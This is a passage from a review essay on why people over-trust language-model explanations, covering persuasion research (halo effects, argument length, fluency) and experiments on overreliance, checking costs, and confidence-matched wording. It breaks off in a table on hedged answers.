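Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Between Knowledge and Care*, describe something like the halo effect. They interviewed 21 people with type 2 diabetes and had seven endocrinologists score answers from four AI systems. They use the term *fluency illusion* to mean that polished language tends to suggest more authority than the medical content deserves. The term is useful for describing a pattern in the interviews and ratings, but they did not vary the polish of an answer while keeping its content the same, so they could not show that polish was the cause. Patients also may not follow an AI's answer even when it sounds authoritative. One patient reported always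 following the doctor when the doctor and the AI disagreed.

The endocrinologists scored both clarity and accuracy, but a correlation between those scores would not show that clarity makes an answer seem accurate. Thorndike's figures have the same weakness. Careful writers may also be careful with facts, and a clear statement is easier to verify. A proper test would give people the same claims in polished and clumsy prose and ask how likely the claims are to be true.

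The second inference is a guess about performance that people haven't seen, so it is at most the weak form of the halo effect, and it may not be a halo effect at all. Calculus and arithmetic are related abilities, and someone who can do the first can nearly always do the second. A general halo effect would raise expectations for everything else after one success, but in the survey by Vafa and colleagues, a model's answer changed people's expectations only for some other questions, depending on their content. People seem instead to be applying a theory of which abilities go together, and that theory describes human abilities more accurately than those of models.

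If so, changing the style of a model's answers would not correct the second inference, but showing people a record of the easy tasks the model fails might correct it.

### Counting reasons instead of weighing them

Readers may also use the number of arguments as a shortcut for judging a case, assuming that a good one has many reasons behind it. The standard experiment is in Petty and Cacioppo's *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality* (1984). Students read a message in favour of a new graduation exam, with three or nine arguments, either strong or weak. Some believed the exam would begin the next year, and others in ten years.

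Students with nothing at stake responded to the number of arguments rather than their quality, while students who might have to take the exam responded to quality. According to *論拠の質と数は区別しよう*, a Japanese summary of the study, extra arguments made a strong message more persuasive to the second group and a weak message less persuasive.

Petty and Cacioppo used a pilot study to sort strong arguments from weak ones, so a "strong" argument is partly one that similar students had already found convincing. Many later experiments confirmed that argument quality matters to involved readers, but *ISSA Proceedings 2002* observes that many of them reused the original material, so they are not fully independent tests.

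Studies have not always replicated the effect of quantity. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* also compared nine arguments with three, and created high involvement by letting students vote on their own final exam questions. Neither the number of arguments nor involvement had a significant effect. However, the arguments were of only moderate quality, and the mention of an exam may have made everyone read carefully, so the study may not have tested the shortcut fairly.

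Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, came closer to testing length alone. They always used three arguments, each either long (around 160 words) or short (71 to 83 words). The long versions had more detail but essentially the same information, and people in a pilot study found the long and short versions about equally strong.

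The message argued against preserving the environment, which nearly all the 120 students favoured. One or two weeks earlier, Wood and colleagues had asked them to list facts about the issue and relevant things they had done, to measure how much they could draw on when judging the arguments. The table shows their opinions after reading, averaged over strong and weak messages, on a scale from 1 to 15. Higher numbers mean the message persuaded them more. The average before reading was 2.2.

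| What readers could recall about the issue | Long message | Short message |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 5.4 | 3.9 |
| A moderate amount | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| A lot | 3.5 | 3.4 |

Length had a statistically significant effect only on readers who could recall little. The difference between the groups fell short of significance, so this is not firm evidence that length affected them differently.

Readers who recalled little still rated the strong messages as more valid (about 10.5 out of 15) than the weak ones (about 6.4), yet the weak messages changed their opinions at least as much. They also rated the speaker as no more expert when the message was long. Length seems to have changed their opinions without making either the arguments or the speaker look better, which fits a rule of thumb better than a halo effect. With 8 to 14 people in each condition, however, the study could have missed small differences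 in the ratings.

Chaiken (1980) found that people with little at stake changed their minds more after one argument from a likeable speaker than after five from an unlikeable one. For people with more at stake, the five arguments were slightly more persuasive. A friendly chatbot might therefore persuade a casual user with a single reason.

### Reasons with nothing in them

People might use an even cruder shortcut and accept any reason at all. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, tested this at a university copying machine. An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use it and asked to go first. The experimenter gave some people no reason, some a real reason ("because I'm in a rush"), and others an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person, and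 large if the experimenter had more.

| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% of 15 people | 24% of 25 |
| Empty | 93% of 15 | 24% of 25 |
| Real | 94% of 16 | 42% of 24 |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people follow a script of agreeing to a favour when given a reason, and that they consider the reason itself only when agreeing would inconvenience them. The famous part of this result comes from two groups of only 15 people each. Fourteen agreed after the empty reason and nine after no reason. An exact test of those two groups alone gives a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The published test was significant, but it combined the groups given empty and real reasons. One of the two experimenters also knew the hypothesis.

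*Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) reports three further studies at copying machines. In the first, with 82 people, fewer agreed when the experimenter's excuse was not wanting to wait than when it was feeling sick, so people pay attention to the reason at least some of the time. The other two studies, with 42 and 96 people, failed to replicate the original result.

Letting a stranger use a copying machine first is very different from trusting a chatbot, because it is a courtesy and doesn't require believing anything. Acting on medical or legal advice is more like granting the large favour, where the empty reason had no effect.

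### Ease of reading and technical detail

Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, tested whether long words make a writer seem clever, as many students hope. In three experiments, readers judged the writers of more complex texts less intelligent. In one, Oppenheimer had replaced words in university application essays with longer synonyms. The proposed reason is *processing fluency*, the ease with which a reader takes in a text. People seem to treat ease as a sign of quality and to blame the writer when a text is hard to read.

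A difficult typeface also lowered readers' opinion of the author, although the words were the same. But when an obvious fault such as faint printing explained the difficulty, readers overcorrected and judged the author more favourably. The effect therefore depends on why people think the text is hard to read.

In 2007, Alter and colleagues reported that a hard-to-read font made people reason more carefully about tricky mathematics problems. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015) combined that experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it and found no effect. So if a model's prose were harder to read, people might believe it less without checking it more carefully.

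Technical detail can make an explanation more appealing even when it is irrelevant. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg and colleagues showed people good and bad explanations of psychological findings. The bad ones merely restated the finding. Some versions also mentioned brain scans or brain areas, which added nothing to the argument. The neuroscience made explanations more satisfying to ordinary adults and students on a neuroscience course, and made the bad ones seem much better to them, but it did not have this effect on experts.

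The versions with neuroscience were also longer, so length could have caused the difference. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins separated the two in 2015 and found that people preferred longer explanations and, separately, explanations with neuroscience. In both studies, people rated how satisfying an explanation was. Everyone was told the findings were real, so the results don't show whether neuroscience makes people believe a false claim.

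Readers disliked the long words in Oppenheimer's study but liked the technical terms in the neuroscience studies. This may be because the long words only replaced shorter ones, while the neuroscience seemed to give a cause for the phenomenon being explained.

### The feeling of understanding and the act of explaining

Two other accounts concern what happens in the reader's mind, and they disagree about what should happen when people write an explanation themselves.

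Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets, and then to write out, step by step, how some of them work. When people rated their understanding again, the ratings fell, because trying to explain the devices had exposed gaps they hadn't known about. Rozenblit and Keil call the original overestimate the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It was much weaker for facts, such as the names of capital cities, and for procedures, such as how to bake a cake, so general overconfidence alone doesn't explain it.

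If the idea applies to language models, someone who follows each sentence of an explanation may feel they understand why the answer is right, and would discover their mistake only if they had to reproduce the argument. This goes beyond the original finding, which was about people's knowledge of devices, not their belief in a source.

*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991), a review, argues that explaining a claim makes people more confident that it is true. In one supporting experiment (Ross et al., 1977), students read a psychiatric patient's history and explained why the patient might later have done something, such as committing suicide or running for office. They then rated that event as more likely, even though they knew it was hypothetical. Koehler proposes that people have to treat a claim as true briefly to explain it, and that they then interpret the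 evidence to fit and give less thought to the alternatives.

Someone who only reads a model's explanation does less of this work, but still considers the question in terms of one answer. On this account, an explanation of a rival answer should undo part of the effect.

### When it is reasonable to trust detail

Trusting detail can be reasonable, because detail from a person often indicates knowledge. Someone who is guessing usually runs out of specifics or hesitates to invent them. Wood and colleagues suggest that people learn from experience to treat longer messages as stronger, if strong messages have tended to be longer.

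Suppose that half of the people who answer a question know the answer and half are guessing. Of those who know, 80% give a detailed explanation, compared with 20% of those who are guessing. Out of 100 people, 50 give a detailed explanation, and 40 of those 50 know the answer. A listener who hears a detailed explanation should therefore be 80% confident that the speaker knows.

Suppose that a model also answers half the questions correctly, but writes a detailed explanation 95% of the time whether its answer is right or wrong. A detailed explanation then doesn't make an answer more likely to be right, so a reader should be 50% confident in it. The rule a reader learned from people is sound for them, but applying it to the model will make the reader 30 points too confident.

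This account differs from the others mainly in predicting that readers will learn from experience. A reader with a sensible but outdated rule should give it up after seeing enough detailed wrong answers. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, a neutral explanation increased reliance even though people received feedback after each decision. But they made only 20 decisions, which may be too few to unlearn such a rule.

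### What the accounts predict

Three changes to an experiment would help separate these accounts. Researchers could add filler with no new reasons or evidence. They could make the prose clumsier but keep its claims and length. Or they could show people the answer alone and ask them to write the explanation. The table shows how each change should affect people's confidence in the answer. The first two columns compare the altered text with the model's ordinary explanation, and the third compares writing an explanation with seeing only the answer.

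| Account | Filler added | Prose roughened | Reader writes the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halo from polished prose | No rise, and a fall if the filler spoils the prose | Falls | No change |
| Number or length as a cue | Rises | No change | Rises with the number of reasons found |
| Any reason will do | No change | No change | No clear prediction |
| Ease of reading | Falls if the text becomes tiring | Falls | Depends on how easily reasons come to mind |
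| Irrelevant technical detail | Rises only if the filler sounds technical | No change if the terms remain | No change without technical terms |
| Illusion of explanatory depth | Rises if readers feel they understand more | Falls if the argument is harder to follow | Falls if gaps appear |
| Explaining causes belief | No change | No change if readers can follow it | Rises |
| Detail as a signal of knowledge | Rises unless readers recognise it as filler | Falls if clumsiness suggests carelessness | No change unless the reader finds new evidence |

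Deriving these predictions from the accounts takes some interpretation, and several causes could operate at once. Making the prose rougher can't distinguish the halo effect from ease of reading, since both predict that it would lower people's confidence. A difficult typeface could, because it makes the text harder to read without making the model's writing worse.

The predictions are about average confidence. None of the changes would give readers a new way to tell right answers from wrong ones, except perhaps writing the explanation.

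### Predictions that researchers have tested with language models

The experiments described earlier bear on some of these predictions but rarely isolate one. The closest evidence on filler is Steyvers and colleagues' finding that long explanations raised confidence more than short ones. This counts against the idea that any reason will do, because the short explanations already gave one. It fits the idea that people use length as a cue, but it also fits the signalling account, because the longer explanations contained more information.

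In the study of headlines by Sharma and colleagues, some responses included only a claim of careful thought, which is roughly similar to the empty reason in Langer's experiment. That claim did not raise trust when people saw a response on its own, but neither did real explanations. Asking people to judge the placebo explanations that Lukassen and colleagues used would be a better test.

People seem to pay some attention to the content of an explanation. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the few self-contradictory explanations persuaded fewer people than the consistent ones. Readers who judged only by length, or by whether the text looked like it gave a reason, would have found both kinds equally persuasive.

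The evidence about prose is harder to interpret. Steyvers and colleagues found an effect of a confident tone, but "I am sure" is a statement about accuracy that a reader has some reason to take into account, so this isn't strictly a halo effect. Marusich and colleagues found that extremely persuasive wording increased reliance no more than neutral wording did. This is some evidence against a strong effect of style, although participants could see the facts of each case.

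Palod and colleagues found that reasoning traces, which are rougher than finished explanations, raised acceptance of right answers about as much as a polished argument did. But traces also differ in content, with doubts and false starts, so the result doesn't show whether rough prose alone would make the same claims more or less persuasive.

If length works as a shortcut, it should also sway people who know less about the subject more, since it affected only the less informed readers in the experiment by Wood and colleagues. Steyvers and colleagues found no sign that people who thought they knew a subject judged answers better than those who didn't, but they compared the two groups only on explanations of ordinary length, so extra length might still affect them differently.

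The accounts disagree most sharply about what happens when people write the explanation themselves, which none of these experiments had them do. Researchers could give everyone the same mixture of right and wrong answers, then have one group explain why each answer is right, another read the model's explanation, and a third do neither. They would need to ask about understanding and belief separately, since Rozenblit and Keil measured understanding and Koehler was concerned with belief. Both could be correct, because a person who tries to explain a wrong answer may discover how little they understand it and still become more convinced that it is true.

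## When people do catch a model's errors

An explanation may persuade readers, but it also gives them something to check, such as a date or a step in an argument. Researchers had this benefit in mind when they first added explanations to classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories, such as genuine and fake hotel reviews.

### The hope that explanations would calibrate trust

In early experiments, people made better decisions when a classifier's answers came with explanations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the explanations could have raised people's scores simply by making them defer to the classifier more. In one of the experiments, people judging hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with a classifier's help, but the classifier alone was right 87% of the time.

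Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the classifier were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law-school admission test (LSAT). The explanations were highlights of influential words in the reviews and short arguments, written by an expert, for the LSAT answers. The comparison group saw the classifier's answer and its confidence, but no explanation.

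On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the classifier's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the classifier's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

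Book reviews were the exception. When the classifier was wrong about one, explanations raised people's accuracy by about 5%. Most people could judge those reviews correctly without help, and they learned after each review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants began to rely on the classifier less after seeing it make obvious mistakes. They proposed this after seeing the results, and the tasks differ in other ways, but the result suggests that people can resist a persuasive explanation when they can easily judge the answer themselves.

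### What checking costs

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues generalized this idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). In their account, a person who receives an answer can accept it without effort, solve the problem alone, or use the explanation to check the answer. People weigh the effort of each option against the benefit of being right, though not always consciously. An explanation therefore reduces overreliance if it makes checking much easier than solving the problem, and if being right is worth the effort of checking.

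Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and a person who either solves the problem or checks the answer will be right 95% of the time. Solving takes 10 minutes, and checking a clear explanation takes 2. If a right answer is worth *V* minutes of the person's time, the three options are worth

accept: 0.70*V*

check: 0.95*V* − 2

solve: 0.95*V* − 10

| Value of a right answer | Accept | Check | Solve | Best choice without an explanation | Best choice with one |
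|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3.5 | 2.75 | −5.25 | Accept | Accept |
| 20 minutes | 14 | 17 | 9 | Accept | Check |
| 60 minutes | 42 | 55 | 47 | Solve | Check |

The explanation prevents errors only for the person in the middle row. The person in the top row doesn't care enough to check, and the person in the bottom row saves eight minutes but would have been just as accurate without the explanation. If checking the explanation also took 10 minutes, it wouldn't change anyone's accuracy.

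The choice also depends on how accurate people think the model is. If the model were right 90% of the time, accepting would be worth 18 minutes to the person in the middle row and checking would be worth 17, so that person would sensibly stop checking and take on all the remaining errors. Someone who wrongly believed that the 70% model was right 90% of the time would also stop checking, but that would be a mistake. Overconfidence in a model can therefore cause overreliance even in a person who weighs benefits and drawbacks carefully.

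### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time suggested an answer. Some participants also saw an explanation, which was a highlighted path to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could find the mistake.

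The table shows how much each change reduced overreliance. The figures are estimates from a statistical model and appear to be differences in log-odds. On that scale, a reduction of 1.74 would lower a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer to about 15%.

| Change | Size of maze | Estimated reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path instead of no explanation | Easy, 10 × 10 | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
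| Highlighted path instead of no explanation | Medium, 25 × 25 | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Highlighted path instead of no explanation | Hard, 50 × 50 | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Highlighted path instead of written directions | Medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Highlighted path instead of written directions | Hard | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Bonus of $0.50 per maze instead of $0.01 | Hard | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

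Highlighted paths clearly reduced overreliance in hard mazes, and a fourth experiment with 114 people replicated this result. The evidence that the paths help more in hard mazes than in easy ones is weaker, because the interval for easy mazes is wide enough to include the effect found in hard ones.

The written directions were lists such as "left, left, up, right", which people had to trace through the maze. Adding them to the suggestion made no detectable difference. Another version coloured the path blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. The group was tiny, but the result fits the account, since people could check the path at a glance.

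In the last experiment, 76 people could earn 100 credits for a maze without an explanation or fewer credits for one with an explanation. They gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted path than for written directions, and about 17 more for a path in a medium maze than in an easy one. These sums are very small, since 100 credits were worth ten cents at most, but they suggest that people valued an explanation for the effort it saved.

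Mistakes are unusually easy to catch in a maze because every one is visible on the page. A language model can support a wrong answer with an invented statistic, and the text may give no sign that the statistic is false. Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately used perfect explanations and caution that real ones are worse.

### Checking facts and checking logic

Results with language models fit this distinction fairly well. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify, on subjects such as Neptune's moons. Some participants saw Wikipedia passages, and others saw GPT-3.5's verdict and explanation, which the model had based on those passages. The table shows how often participants were right overall, on the claims GPT-3.5 judged correctly, and on the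 claims it judged incorrectly.

| What people saw | All claims | GPT-3.5 was right | GPT-3.5 was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

Explanations were as useful as passages overall, and people spent one minute per claim with them instead of two and a half. But when the explanation was wrong, people did worse than those who saw only the claim. Accepting every explanation would have made people right 78% of the time, slightly more often than those who read the explanations actually were. People could read an explanation quickly but still had no quick way to check the facts, and they spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones.

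A logic problem, by contrast, contains everything needed to check an argument. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 university students ten LSAT questions with answers from ChatGPT-5, six of which were correct. One group saw the expert explanations from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, and another saw the model's explanations.

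| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

This is some of the best evidence that a model's explanations can improve judgement. Students who read them accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones, and they were more accurate than the model. But each group had only 20 students, and everyone saw the same four wrong answers, so the result may depend on how convincing those four explanations were. The article also gives identical test statistics for corrections and for overall accuracy, which suggests a copying error in one of them. In a much larger experiment with similar problems, Fernandes and colleagues found that summaries of a model's reasoning did not help.

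Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit with visual puzzles. In one experiment, 27 students solved puzzles in three stages. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same (48.8%) when they saw an explanation. Their confidence barely changed after the answer (from 3.66 to 3.61 out of 5) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation. Half of these explanations were heatmaps rather than text. The researchers suggest that verbal explanations are hard to apply to pictures, much as written directions were hard to trace through a maze.

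Explanations can also raise accuracy without making people better at spotting errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People corrected wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them. The researchers count this as more appropriate reliance, but warn that it does not show explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

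### What people already know

Knowing a subject makes checking easier, since an expert may recognise a mistake without looking anything up. It can also lead people to reject good advice. When participants in the study by Si and colleagues wrongly rejected a correct explanation, the most common reason was personal knowledge or a guess (46.4% of cases). One participant judged a false claim about Alcatraz to be true because of something they half-remembered from a tour.

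In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied people with expertise in a task they cared about. In two tournaments, 23 experienced trivia players competed in teams, each with two AI systems as teammates. On some questions, a team agreed on its own answer, then saw each system's answer, confidence and explanation, and could change its mind. Teams were right 42.8% of the time before seeing the AI answers and 81.7% after. Even someone who always knew which of the two systems to believe would have been right only 77.6% of the time.

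Teams gave up a right answer for a wrong one in 1.7% of the cases where they could have done so. But this measure leaves out teams that had no answer to give up. When teams had no answer or were unsure of theirs, they adopted an AI answer 96.3% of the time, and the AI was right in 73.4% of these cases. In about a quarter of them, teams were relying on an AI that was wrong, and most of those cases count as overreliance in the ordinary sense.

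Confident teams were less likely to follow the AI's advice, whether it was bad or good. Teams that were sure of a wrong answer ignored a correct AI answer 16.9% of the time, compared with 1.1% for teams that were unsure. When one of the two systems repeated the team's mistake and the other was right, teams kept the wrong answer 64.5% of the time, although there were only 31 such cases.

The pattern resembles one found among radiologists. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites work by Jussupow and colleagues in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, while novices were more easily misled by wrong advice. Expertise therefore tends to replace one kind of error with the other, and it improves judgement only if experts mainly doubt the answers that are wrong.

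### Stakes and time

In the maze experiment, people checked more carefully when the bonus made a mistake cost them more, though the difference was only 49 cents. Real decisions can matter far more, but they often leave less time for checking. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a study of clinicians who had no time to read explanations of predictions about individual patients and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. Their request is sensible if checking takes a lot of time or effort, because a doctor can examine a tool's record once but would have to study the explanations for every patient.

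Even when the stakes are high, professionals can accept wrong advice or reject good advice. In their review of earlier work, Gor and colleagues describe physicians who changed correct diagnoses of medical images to match an AI's suggestion, and judges who ignored helpful recommendations about bail. These cases involve prediction tools rather than chatbots, and neither isolates the effect of the stakes.

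### Learning from repeated use

People could also learn when to check by finding out which answers were wrong. The trivia teams saw many results and became better at choosing between two AI systems that disagreed. They chose the right one 27.1% of the time early on and 75.0% later, with the clearest improvement on the hardest questions. Some of this improvement may not be learning, because stronger teams played more of the later matches, which were knockout rounds, and the question themes changed from round to round.

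Participants in Bansal and colleagues' study learned the right answer after each of 50 reviews, but explanations still made them less accurate on the beer reviews that the classifier got wrong. Such feedback may work best when the errors are obvious or follow a pattern, as seems to have been the case with the book reviews.

People who want to know how reliable a chatbot is often have to test it themselves, and their tests may reassure them too much. University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction* describes a study by Tolsdorf and colleagues in which 254 people held 551 open-ended conversations with chatbots. Many asked trick questions and took it as a sign of reliability when the chatbot didn't obviously fail. Trust rose whether or not they noticed a problem. A few correct answers are weak evidence of reliability, since a model that is right 95% of the time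 will answer ten unrelated questions without a mistake in about 60% of tests, and one that is right 99% of the time will do so in about 90%.

### Access to evidence

Showing evidence beside an answer should make the answer easier to check, and sources did help people reject wrong answers in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. But a persuasive explanation may reduce this benefit. In the study by Si and colleagues, when GPT-3.5 was wrong, people who saw both its explanation and the Wikipedia passages were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for those who saw only the passages. The difference was not significant with 16 people in each group, but there was no sign that the explanation helped.

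Trivia players switched away from wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited specific clues from the question. The researchers did not vary the explanations, so the difference may have arisen because better AI systems cited more clues. Players named an explanation as their reason for only 4.4% of revisions, compared with 54.8% for agreement between the two systems and 35.0% for their own knowledge. They tended to choose explanations that contained quotations, but coherent reasoning was a better sign that the answer was right. Citing evidence from the question was one of the few features associated with both players' choices and correct answers.

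People don't always check a model's answers, even when they easily can. *The Decision to Verify* reports an experiment in which 199 people answered six factual questions with a chatbot that was wrong half the time. They could consult any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited, but they still accepted wrong answers. Whether they checked depended mainly on their earlier attitudes, such as their trust in chatbots, and less on the answer itself. Some people always checked and others never did, so neither group was targeting the answers that most needed checking. Participants earned £0.10 per question answered, apparently whether or not they were right, which gave them little reason to make an effort.

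Asking the chatbot a follow-up question may not help either. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted errors in the replies of a chatbot that 77 people used to rank survival items, summarise an article and plan a trip. People who let fewer errors through tended to read the task carefully first and edit what they pasted. Those who let more through copied whole passages, and some hesitated over an error, asked about it and then accepted it anyway.

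### What real conversations show

In the everyday conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, which had none of an experiment's artificial rewards, users usually moved on without visibly questioning an answer, but how often they questioned answers varied widely. Among the 18,847 conversations with at least five replies to checkable answers, the most sceptical tenth were those in which users questioned or disputed about 71% of answers or more. These made up 14.0% of the conversations that began with a request for technical help and 5.2% of those about writing. One possible reason is that people check more when checking takes less effort, and a user can often test technical advice by trying it, but the records don't show whether users did so.

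The answers rarely gave users much to inspect. Biswas and Lin's software detected appeals to research, experts or other authorities in 31.9% of answers, and web addresses in 1.33%. In a small manual check, only about two-thirds of the detected appeals were genuine. At that rate, about 16 answers would appeal to an authority for every one that included a web address.

The transcripts don't show what users believed. Someone who moves on without questioning an answer may doubt it but not care, and someone who asks "Are you sure?" may already believe it and want reassurance. The data also exclude answers that received no reply, so they omit both users who left satisfied and users who gave up. The language model's labels are uncertain too, because a single reviewer checked only a sample of the cases it labeled as challenges, and that check can't measure how many challenges the model missed.

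Researchers could ask users after each answer how likely it is to be correct, but asking might make them think harder. A less intrusive study could ask after a few randomly chosen answers and compare users' later behaviour with that of people who were never asked.

### From paid volunteers to real use

The rates of overreliance in these experiments are poor estimates of how often people are misled in daily life. Most experiments used models that were wrong 20% to 50% of the time. People used to a more accurate chatbot may check answers about as often as is sensible in daily life, which is too rarely for the experiment. Trivia questions also have short, definite answers, while a user with a medical or legal question may need to judge a long reply in which one detail is wrong.

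Other differences between experiments and real use could make people seem either better or worse at catching errors than they usually are. People who ask their own questions may know the background and care about the result, but they may also be asking because they can't judge the answer. The trivia players were experts who enjoyed the task, saw two competing answers and soon learned the result. Gor and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to medical diagnosis or legal review. According to *The Decision to Verify*, Kim and others found in 2024 that people who answered medical questions with an AI's help checked other sources less often, and were less accurate, than people without it.

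The influence of effort on checking is more likely to hold in other settings than any particular percentage, because it appeared both when researchers changed the explanation and when they changed the reward. But even when checking is easy and the stakes are high, people won't necessarily check an answer they see no reason to doubt. The lawyers who cited invented cases risked a penalty from the court and could have looked the cases up. If people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, the lawyers' failure to check makes sense only if they thought an invented case so unlikely that even a quick search seemed unnecessary.

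## Bringing people's confidence closer to the model's reliability

People rarely check an answer they have no reason to doubt. One remedy is to give them a reason, such as a notice that the chatbot makes mistakes, but a notice that applies equally to every answer also casts doubt on the correct ones. A fall in trust, or even in overreliance, is therefore not enough to show that a remedy works.

### What a remedy has to achieve

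Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right. The table compares what people might do with no remedy, a blanket warning, or a remedy that singles out doubtful answers.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers lost | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 72 of 80 (90%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 8 | 76 |
| Blanket warning | 56 of 80 (70%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 24 | 64 |
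| Doubtful answers marked | 68 of 80 (85%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 12 | 78 |

The warning cuts overreliance by a quarter, but people reject 16 more right answers while accepting only four fewer wrong ones. The warning is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Marking doubtful answers leads people to accept six fewer wrong answers and reject four more right ones.

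A good remedy increases the difference between how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. This difference is 10 percentage points in the first two rows and 35 in the third. A remedy that can't improve discrimination in this way may still improve calibration, which helps people decide how much to rely on an answer.

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) found this trade-off in doctors' decisions too. Doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms, then saw a simulated AI's diagnosis and decided again. When the AI disagreed with them and was wrong, they switched to its diagnosis 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. When the AI was right, they rejected its diagnosis 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% otherwise. The researchers recorded trust but did not control it, so other differences may have contributed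 to these results.

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Steyvers and colleagues tested a rule that chooses an explanation's wording based on the model's confidence. The rule uses the explanations from their second experiment, which described the model as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure".

| Model | "Not sure" | "Somewhat sure" | "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Up to 0.65 | 0.65 to 0.75 | Above 0.75 |
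| PaLM 2 | Up to 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.70 | Above 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | Up to 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.60 | Above 0.60 |

An answer with a model confidence of 0.46, as in the toy example at the start, would therefore come with "I am not sure".

Steyvers and colleagues estimated this rule's effect from existing responses, without running an experiment that used it. Participants had seen the three kinds of wording regardless of the model's confidence, so the wording matched the rule by chance in roughly a third of cases. The researchers kept only those responses and recalculated both measures.

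| Model | People's ECE, default → matched | Model's ECE | People's AUC, default → matched | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.264 → 0.150 | 0.104 | 0.589 → 0.694 | 0.751 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.291 → 0.225 | 0.154 | 0.602 → 0.652 | 0.746 |
| GPT-4o | 0.165 → 0.111 | 0.141 | 0.593 → 0.689 | 0.781 |

Both gaps narrowed for all three models. The matched wording closed about two-thirds of the discrimination gap for GPT-3.5, half for GPT-4o and a third for PaLM 2, which means people became better at telling which answers to believe. Results were similar in the third experiment, which varied the tone.

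The gains would probably be smaller in a real product, because the researchers chose the thresholds that gave the best results on the same responses they used to measure the improvement. Averaged over all the thresholds they tried for GPT-3.5, people's AUC was 0.649 and their ECE was 0.203, so the gain was a little over half of that in the table. Participants also saw mostly unmatched wording, whereas people who always saw matched wording might learn to rely on it or stop noticing it.

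People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate under the rule. Suppose a model gives option C a probability of 0.40 and each of the other three options 0.20. A reader who learns that C is probably wrong should still choose it unless they know something about the alternatives, and most participants had no such knowledge. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps a reader who can look it up, ask someone or postpone the decision, but these participants had to answer using only their own knowledge and the model's response.

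### Hedging in the first person

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any source they liked. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. These answers came from Microsoft's Copilot, and half of them were right. In two of the groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge was no clue to whether the answer was right.

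| What people saw | Same answer as the AI | Confidence in the AI's answer, 1 to 5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 3.95 | 63.9% |
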